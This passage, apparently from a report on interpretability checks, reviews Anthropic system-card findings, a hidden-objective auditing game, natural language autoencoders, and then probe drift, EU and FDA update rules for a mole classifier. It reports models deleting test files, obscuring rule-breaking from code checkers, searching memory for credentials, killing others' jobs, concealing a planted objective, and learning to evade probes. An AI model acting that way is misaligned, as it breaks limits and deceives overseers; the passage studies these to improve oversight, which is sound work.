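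Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore be somewhat easier to misuse in practice than its test results suggest. Another possible explanation, according to Anthropic, is that suspecting a test helps the model recognise harmful requests. In that case, suppressing the suspicion would weaken a defence that also works outside tests.

The team also used the activation oracle to look for suspicion that the model never wrote down. It sampled 50 tokens from each response to the blackmail test and counted the response as positive if the oracle's description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation in 2% of its descriptions, and the errors were independent, about 64% of responses (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) would count as positive with no suspicion present. The high rates Anthropic found are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the oracle's error rate, and the fall in the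 rate after steering is better evidence.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a larger effort, which monitored activations during reinforcement learning. The procedure had five steps:

1. Choose concepts such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), deception and distress, and find SAE features for them.
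2. Sample training transcripts at intervals and record each feature's highest activation on each one.
3. Flag a transcript if that activation is in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
4. Have a Claude model group the flagged transcripts and discard groups where the feature had an innocent cause, such as a passage of fiction about deception.
5. Filter the rest for worrying behaviour and have people review the worst groups.

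The threshold in step 3 controls the amount of work. If 100,000 training transcripts resembled the calibration set, each feature would flag about 1,000 of them whether or not anything was wrong. The threshold doesn't indicate how many bad transcripts the procedure misses.

In one flagged transcript, the task required the model to delete files, but a bug had left out the deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it planned this. The solution was valid, so training would have rewarded it. Anthropic was concerned that such rewards could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. The behaviour alone would probably have looked harmless, so this is a good example of what monitoring internals can add.

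Anthropic reports that it sometimes corrected training problems that the monitoring revealed. This is the clearest case in the cards of a check on internals leading to a change, but the card does not give the number of corrections or compare the model with one trained without them.

### When the tools disagree

Anthropic also used the activation oracle, which it had renamed the activation verbalizer, on individual transcripts. In one, the model used macros despite instructions not to, and added an unused variable called `No_macro_used=True`. The model's written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the verbalizer's descriptions of those tokens included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

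In another transcript, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading for about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no active SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but the comparison can never provide evidence against the verbalizer if researchers treat agreement as confirmation and attribute every disagreement to the SAE. The team also did not test whether these internal representations affected the model's behavior.

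Estimates of test awareness show a similar disagreement. In the main behavioural audit, the verbalizer indicated unspoken awareness in about 29% of conversations. A separate awareness probe correlated only weakly with these results, and the team considered the probe noisy. As a control, the team ran the verbalizer on about 2,700 model turns from real coding sessions and found signs of awareness in only seven. This suggests that the verbalizer doesn't indicate test awareness indiscriminately, although ordinary coding sessions rarely resemble the dramatic situations in the audit.

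Anthropic considered the 29% low enough to conclude, together with its other evidence, that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations. The card does not include a limit set in advance, so it is unclear what percentage would have led to a different conclusion.

### The 24-hour gate

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also introduced a check that could block a decision. For 24 hours, it kept the first deployable version out of internal tools that let the model act on its own, such as its coding agent. During that time, researchers from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments. One repeated the automated behavioural audit while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. Research leaders reviewed the combined recommendation before lifting the restriction.

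The assessments found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use went ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. Early versions searched the memory of running processes for credentials, and one shut down other people's evaluation jobs when a researcher asked it to stop a single job.

Anthropic attributes the failure partly to the test conditions. Its automated auditor struggled to simulate very long working sessions, the worst behaviour was rare, and the short deadline encouraged testers to look for obvious faults. The version of the audit that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested would have had the same weaknesses, since it also relied on simulated sessions and changing a model's internals cannot reveal how it would behave in untested situations.

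Anthropic later limited the release to a small group of partners because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, not because of any results from the white-box analyses.

### Later system cards

Anthropic used similar probing for Claude Opus 4.7. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 placed the analysis of internals under the heading "Reliability of this assessment". This suggests that the analysis now serves mainly to help readers judge how far to trust the behavioural tests. The executive summary's account of the model's alignment draws on those tests and on monitoring of the model's use within Anthropic, but includes no findings from its internals.

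In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It did so because it was more uncertain after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

Outsiders can do little to verify the analyses, because Anthropic trained the models, built the tools and chose which transcripts to publish. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also objects that the evaluations are increasingly automated, with Claude models doing much of the work of assessing other Claude models. The objection applies to the white-box work too, because Claude models sort the flagged transcripts and the verbalizer is a version of Claude.

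Anthropic tested for one form of bias by having models score transcripts that it labelled as the work of either Claude or another developer's model. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured those labelled "Claude" by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This suggests little open favouritism, but changing the label would not expose blind spots that the grader and the model under test share.

### An audit with a known answer

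Researchers can plant a fault in a model to test an audit, just as they can to test a method of comparing two models. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an audit tested this way on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The planted objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the language model that these errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it never to reveal this objective.

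Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents that described the errors. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active SAE features until it found one for errors in reward models.

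Anthropic could find the same documents equally well with an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the prompt. Although the SAE seemed to have revealed knowledge that the model was hiding, the team may not have needed the model's internals, because the prompt and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly.

The SAE had a clearer advantage in a harder case. Searching the training data with one of the model's chocolate-filled recipes returned only more recipes. When applied to the model as it wrote the recipe, the SAE showed features for errors in reward models as well as features for cooking. Switching the reward-model features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate, so these features helped cause the behavior.

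Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, since only four teams took part and a real fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it. It also acknowledges that the work does not settle whether interpretability helps audits in practice. Auditors also have an advantage when they know there is a planted fault to find.

### Natural language autoencoders

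Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) aim to make activations readable without a dictionary of features. An NLA has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer turns an activation h into a written explanation e, and the activation reconstructor turns e back into an activation ĥ:

h → e → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ similar to h. An SAE works on the same principle, but uses a sparse list of numbers instead of text. If the explanation omits something important about h, the reconstructor should be unable to recover it.

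Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted motivation, this time without giving the auditor the training data used to plant it. An auditor with an NLA identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without one, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement in the condition where the fourth team had failed. However, the auditor still missed the motivation in at least 85% of attempts, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden motivation.

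Anthropic calls false explanations the method's most important limitation. In one example, the explanation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" although the text contained nothing like it. Readers can catch such mistakes by looking at the original text, but they can't check claims about the model's unspoken reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

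False statements can persist partly because the training objective rewards explanations that allow a good reconstruction. A false detail can help with that if it resembles the truth in some way the reconstructor uses. For example, an invented sentence in the right style might convey the style of the original. Recurrence is only partial protection, because a verbalizer could repeat the same mistake.

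Compute also limits where developers can use the method. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run one on every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. SAE features require little enough compute to scan many transcripts, so a developer could use them to choose a few to examine with an NLA. Anthropic has released its code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can test the error rate.

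### Training against a check

A developer with a check that detects bad behaviour could add the check's result to the training loss so that the model learns to pass. The main objection is that a model can learn to pass the check without changing the bad behaviour.

Suppose the mole classifier represents a ruler as (1, 0) in a two-neuron layer, and both the output layer and a ruler probe read that direction. The supplier adds a penalty of λ(w·h)², where w = (1, 0) is the probe's direction and h is the layer's activation. The table shows three possible results for a photograph with a ruler.

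| Result of training | Activation for the ruler | Penalty | Ruler's effect on the referral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (1, 0) | λ | 1 |
| The network stops representing rulers | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The ruler's direction and the output weights turn by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The last two results both remove the penalty. If rulers help to predict the labels in the training photographs, the last result has the lower total loss, because the network can still use them. The supplier would then have the same fault and a probe that no longer detects it. Retraining the probe at every step would make this harder, but the network might then learn an encoding that a linear probe cannot read well.

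The auditing game provides related evidence from behaviour. Before the researchers trained the model to keep its objective secret, its answers readily disclosed that objective, which was to get high scores from reward models. The training stopped the disclosures but left the objective in place. Because the researchers intended this, the result doesn't show how often concealment would happen by accident, but it does show that training can stop a model from failing a check, here a direct question, without removing the problem the check was meant to detect.

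Training on behaviour alone can reward a model for merely appearing to perform well. A check on internals may show whether the model reached a correct answer for the right reason. Some earlier results support using internals in training. Rewarding networks for matching known DNA motifs also improved their recovery of a hidden one, and Ning and colleagues' limits on feature drift helped language models retain earlier abilities.

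In both of those cases, though, evading the measure would have done little to improve the network's accuracy. Real motifs help to predict how proteins bind to DNA, so readability and accuracy favoured similar filters. By contrast, removing a network's reliance on a ruler that predicts the label makes it less accurate on its training data. Training on a check is probably safest where the behaviour it rewards also helps with the task, and riskiest where that behaviour hurts performance.

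It can also be unclear whether to strengthen or weaken a feature. In one transcript where Claude Mythos Preview was searching for credentials, Anthropic strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code", and the model became more likely to refuse the task. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour. A penalty on this feature might therefore discourage bad behaviour in some situations but remove a check on it in others. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so a penalty that helped early could do harm later.

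Anthropic used the monitoring to find faulty training tasks but never used feature activations as a direct training signal. It has a similar rule for the reasoning that its models write before answering, and Anthropic (2025) confirmed that it had followed that rule for Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting a faulty task changes what the model learns to do without rewarding it for a particular pattern of activations. A developer who keeps revising the training until the monitor stops flagging transcripts is still selecting for models that the monitor doesn't flag. But a few dozen human decisions give a model far less opportunity to adapt to the monitor than a penalty applied at every training step.

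The supplier could compare the two approaches on a small scale. It would train one copy of the classifier with the ruler penalty and another on photographs with the rulers edited out. It would then add rulers to new photographs of moles and count how many referrals changed in each copy. If the penalised copy passed the probe but its referrals still changed, the supplier would know that the penalty had hidden the fault from the probe without removing it.

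## Deciding when an updated model must be checked again

A check before release covers only one version of a network, and the clinic gets a new version every month. Repeating every check each time would be safest, but some updates barely change the network, while others invalidate most of what people knew about it. The supplier needs a rule for deciding when June's network counts as a new model, meaning that the supplier must retest January's explanations before applying them to it.

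### Four criteria for a new model

The simplest rule is that any change of weights makes a new model. A supplier can apply it by comparing two files, and nobody can dispute the result. Other rules are based on a change in behaviour, a change in internal representation, or a change outside limits agreed in advance. Each case below is hard to decide under at least one of these rules.

| Case | Weights | Behaviour | Representation | What needs checking again |
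|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier reorders a layer's neurons, along with their connections | Change | Same | Depends on the measure | Anything that refers to particular neurons or directions |
| The clinic refers patients at a score of 0.4 instead of 0.5 | Same | Changes | Same | Statements about which scores lead to a referral |
| An update sets the output weight on "ragged border" to zero | Change | Changes | Same | Circuits and attributions, but not probes |
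| The clinic buys a new camera | Same | May change | Same network, unfamiliar inputs | General claims about what the network relies on |

The weights rule is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Quantisation alters nearly every weight, yet almost all the probes in Duan's study still worked afterwards. But the rule would not require a check when the clinic buys a camera, even though the claim "the network mainly looks at the border" might be false for the new photographs.

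Doctors care most about behaviour, but a behavioural rule misses drift like that found by Si and Qin, where activations changed a lot but accuracy barely changed. The rule also depends on the test photographs. If none of the 500 test photographs contains a ruler, two networks can give the same outputs for all of them even though only one relies on rulers.

A rule based on representation would detect drift, but the result depends on the measure. If an update rotated all of a layer's activations by 40 degrees, comparing each photograph's activations before and after the update would show a large change, but comparing the similarities between photographs would show none. Neither measure would detect that a later layer had stopped using the concept "ragged border".

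Limits agreed in advance can combine the other rules. The supplier might allow monthly retraining as long as accuracy stays above 0.89, every probe's AUC stays within 0.05 of its original value, and switching off the ruler feature changes no more than ten of 500 referrals. A limit on the change since the previous month could miss slow drift, so the supplier should measure change from January's version. People can only set limits for the faults they think of, so an update could meet every limit and still rely on a new shortcut.

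This last rule is still the most useful of the four, provided that any change of weights, threshold or data source triggers the checks. It also allows different answers for different explanations, so June's network may count as the same model for the heat maps but a new one for the probes.

### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes to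 the system and its performance that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation.

The supplier could therefore retrain the mole classifier every month without a new assessment if it had documented the retraining properly. Adding "urgent referral" as a third answer would be harder to defend as a planned change unless the original documents covered it.

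Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to take measures against any loops that remain. Suppose the classifier misses 10 of 100 melanomas. Doctors would have caught all ten, but they see the network's answer before labelling and accept it in half of these cases. Five melanomas then enter the next training set labelled "no referral needed". Testing against those labels would also reveal only five of the network's ten misses. The supplier could reduce both problems by having doctors label some photographs before they see the network's answer.

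Under Article 72, the provider must also collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of such products, so the later date probably applies to the clinic. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the additions and deletions.

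A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change. A recital to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which suggests that planned updates would not count. But a classifier sold before August 2028 may never have had the assessment under the Act in which such updates are planned. A new architecture is more clearly a change of design.

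The Act's requirements on interpretability are general. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users, here the clinic, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any capabilities that help explain the output and list the changes to the system that were determined in advance. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that affects them, but only for systems listed in Annex III. A patient could not rely on this right if the classifier were high-risk only because it is a medical device.

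These articles do not specify a method, set a standard for how faithful an explanation must be, or require anyone to examine activations. They also do not require a provider to retest old explanations after each update. A provider may still have an indirect duty to do so, because transparency is one of the requirements that a substantial modification can affect. If an unplanned update made the explanations in the instructions false, it would arguably be a substantial modification even if accuracy had not changed. This is an inference from the definition, and regulators may not accept it.

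Even these requirements could become narrower for medical devices. The European Union has instructed the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply. Those articles include the rules on transparency, human oversight and feedback loops.

### Change control plans in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise future changes to a device together with the device itself. It does this by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts, which for the clinic's classifier might contain the following:

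- The description of modifications allows monthly retraining of the same architecture on photographs from named cameras.
- The modification protocol states which photographs the supplier will use, how it will retrain and test the network, what results it will accept, and how the update will reach the clinic.
- The impact assessment considers, for example, whether a month of photographs from one camera could make the network worse for the others.

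Congress added the legal basis for predetermined change control plans in December 2022. According to the previous edition of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a change that follows an authorised plan does not need a new submission, even if it would otherwise have needed one. A plan can cover both automatic and manual updates. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

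Changes outside the plan can still require a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current edition includes a flowchart for deciding when one is needed. For many devices, a change needs a submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. A network from a new architecture search would probably need one unless the plan had allowed for it, and so would the "urgent referral" answer.

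The 2024 edition also affects what counts as the same device, because it treats an authorised plan as one of the device's technological characteristics. The FDA therefore in effect authorises a network together with a range of permitted changes. Under the most common route to market, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare against the version that preceded any changes made under it. Like the supplier's comparison with January's network, this stops a series of small changes from moving the baseline.

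The FDA classes photographs used to compare architectures or hyperparameters as "tuning data", and expects separate test data, generally from different sites. The supplier therefore could not run the final test on the photographs it had used to choose among its 400 designs.

The protocol has four recommended components: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. None is specifically about explanations or a network's internals. A plan could therefore permit an update that keeps the required accuracy but changes the reasons for the model's referrals. The law lets the FDA require labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended. The agency could use these powers if a wrong explanation made the device unsafe, but they are not a general requirement to keep explanations valid. The supplier would have to write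 its own limits for probes and heat maps into the protocol.

### Monitors and explanations in service

Neither set of rules requires activation monitors, though some developers use them. Duan describes them as an increasingly common part of the safety systems around deployed language models, but does not name a product that uses one. The study tested open models outside any product, so its results do not show how often developers leave a stale monitor running.

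A developer can avoid some of this maintenance with a guardrail that reads only text, such as Llama Guard. It is easier to reuse after an update because it doesn't depend on the model's activations, but for the same reason it can't detect anything the model has not written. Where a monitor reads the activations may also matter. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the model's response lost 0.082 AUC after updates, compared with 0.030 for probes on the user's prompt. Probes that monitor answers as the model writes them may therefore degrade more after updates than the main results suggest.

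Tools that track explanations over time usually calculate the same summary of the attributions at intervals and raise an alert if it changes too much. For the clinic, the summary could be the share of each heat map that falls within the mole's border, averaged over many photographs. An alert alone would not show whether the network or the photographs had changed, so the supplier should run both the old and new networks on both the old and new photographs.

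| | January photographs | June photographs |
|---|---|---|
| January network | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| June network | 0.69 | 0.55 |

In this invented case, the average has fallen by 0.15. The new photographs alone account for 0.12 of the fall and the new weights alone for 0.01, while the other 0.02 appears only when both change. The supplier should check the new camera before attributing the fall to the update.

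Heat maps can stay the same while probes fail, so the supplier still has to test the probes separately.

### A release procedure for the mole classifier

The procedure starts with the search, because the supplier can't reconstruct some records later. It should keep:

- every configuration the search tried, including failed runs, with its score, random seed and length of training;
- the search space, the default settings and the weights of the other near-best networks;
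- a list of which photographs it used for training, for choosing the design and for the final test, with their cameras and sites;
- January's weights, and its activations and heat maps for the reference set;
- the 24 probes, with their thresholds and original AUCs;
- each statement it gives to doctors about how the network works, with the test that supports it.

Privacy rules may treat stored activations as patient data, so the supplier should keep them only for photographs it is allowed to retain. Doctors also need their own version of the records. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who think they have explained a model by handing over a ranking of influential variables, when the people making decisions want to know whether the data can be trusted in all operating conditions. The clinic may find a page listing the cameras and patient groups in the test data more useful than the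 search log.

The next table sets out what each kind of change would trigger.

| Change | Checks before use |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining | Accuracy by camera and skin tone, all 24 probes, the ruler test, every statement given to doctors, and comparison with January's network |
| Quantisation | Accuracy near the referral threshold, all 24 probes, and every dictionary entry mentioned to doctors |
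| New referral threshold | Missed melanomas and unnecessary referrals, and the wording of explanations |
| New camera, same weights | Accuracy, probes and heat maps on photographs from that camera |
| New answer | All of the monthly checks, new tests for the added answer, and a review of whether regulators must assess it |
| New architecture | Everything from the beginning, with new probes and a new dictionary, and the same regulatory review |

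Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning, but only spot checks after quantisation. With so few probes, testing all of them is better. If quantisation had damaged one probe, the supplier would have only a 25% chance of finding it by testing six at random. Spot checks and predictions of which probes will fail are more useful to a developer with thousands of probes.

Any result outside the agreed limits should block the release automatically. The supplier's quality manager and a senior doctor at the clinic should each be able to stop a release even when every check has passed, for instance if they notice a problem that the limits do not cover. Overriding a failed check should require approval from both of them and a written reason. The engineers who trained the update should have no say in that decision, since they have the most interest in releasing it.

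When a check fails, the clinic keeps using the previous version while the supplier does the following:

1. It repeats the check to rule out a fault in the test, such as mislabelled photographs.
2. If a probe failed, it trains a new one with labels on the updated activations. If the new probe works, the supplier can realign the old one, confirm the repair on labelled examples of rare cases, and release the update.
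3. If the new probe fails as well, the network may have lost the feature. The supplier withholds the update and finds out which referrals and which statements to doctors depended on that feature.
4. If the ruler test failed, it corrects the training photographs and retrains the network. It does not train the network to pass the test.
5. It tests the corrected network on photographs it has not used for any earlier attempt. Otherwise it could keep retraining until a version passed by luck.

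Keeping the old version is not always safe. If the clinic has replaced its camera, the old network may do badly on the new photographs, and the update may fail its checks. Doctors would then have to sort those photographs themselves until one version passed. If the supplier discovers a fault after release, it should restore the last sound version and tell the doctors which explanations to disregard.

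### The workload for 24 probes

Duan's published rates give a rough estimate of how many probes would need attention after an update.

| Update | Rate of large drops | Large drops among 24 probes | Unusable probes among 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 53.8% | 12.9 | 3.3 |
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0.5 | 0 |

About 10 probes would therefore drop sharply after ordinary fine-tuning, and fewer than one after quantisation. The contrast does not depend much on how a large drop is defined. When Duan replaced the 0.05 cut-off with values between 0.03 and 0.07, fine-tuning still affected more than 35% of cells and quantisation fewer than 7%. For 24 probes, that is at least eight after fine-tuning and at most one or two after quantisation.

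All these figures assume that the rates carry over to the clinic, which nobody has tested. The rates come from two language models with small adapters, while the clinic's supplier retrains an image classifier, possibly changing every weight. The mix of probes could matter just as much. About 20 or more of the 24 would drop sharply after fine-tuning if all were as fragile as Duan's privacy monitor, but no more than about three would if all were as stable as the refusal monitor.

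Software can run the tests, so most staff time would go on repairs. If an engineer needed half an hour to realign a probe and confirm the result, repairing ten probes a month would take five hours. Labeling could take more time. Doctors can label the reference set once for all 24 properties, but they would have to label new examples whenever the clinic changed its camera or started seeing a different group of patients.

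The supplier should replace the published rates with its own as soon as it can. After six monthly updates, it would have 144 results from its own network. These would provide less information than 144 independent tests, because probes on the same network tend to fail together. They would still be a better guide to the seventh update than rates from language models.
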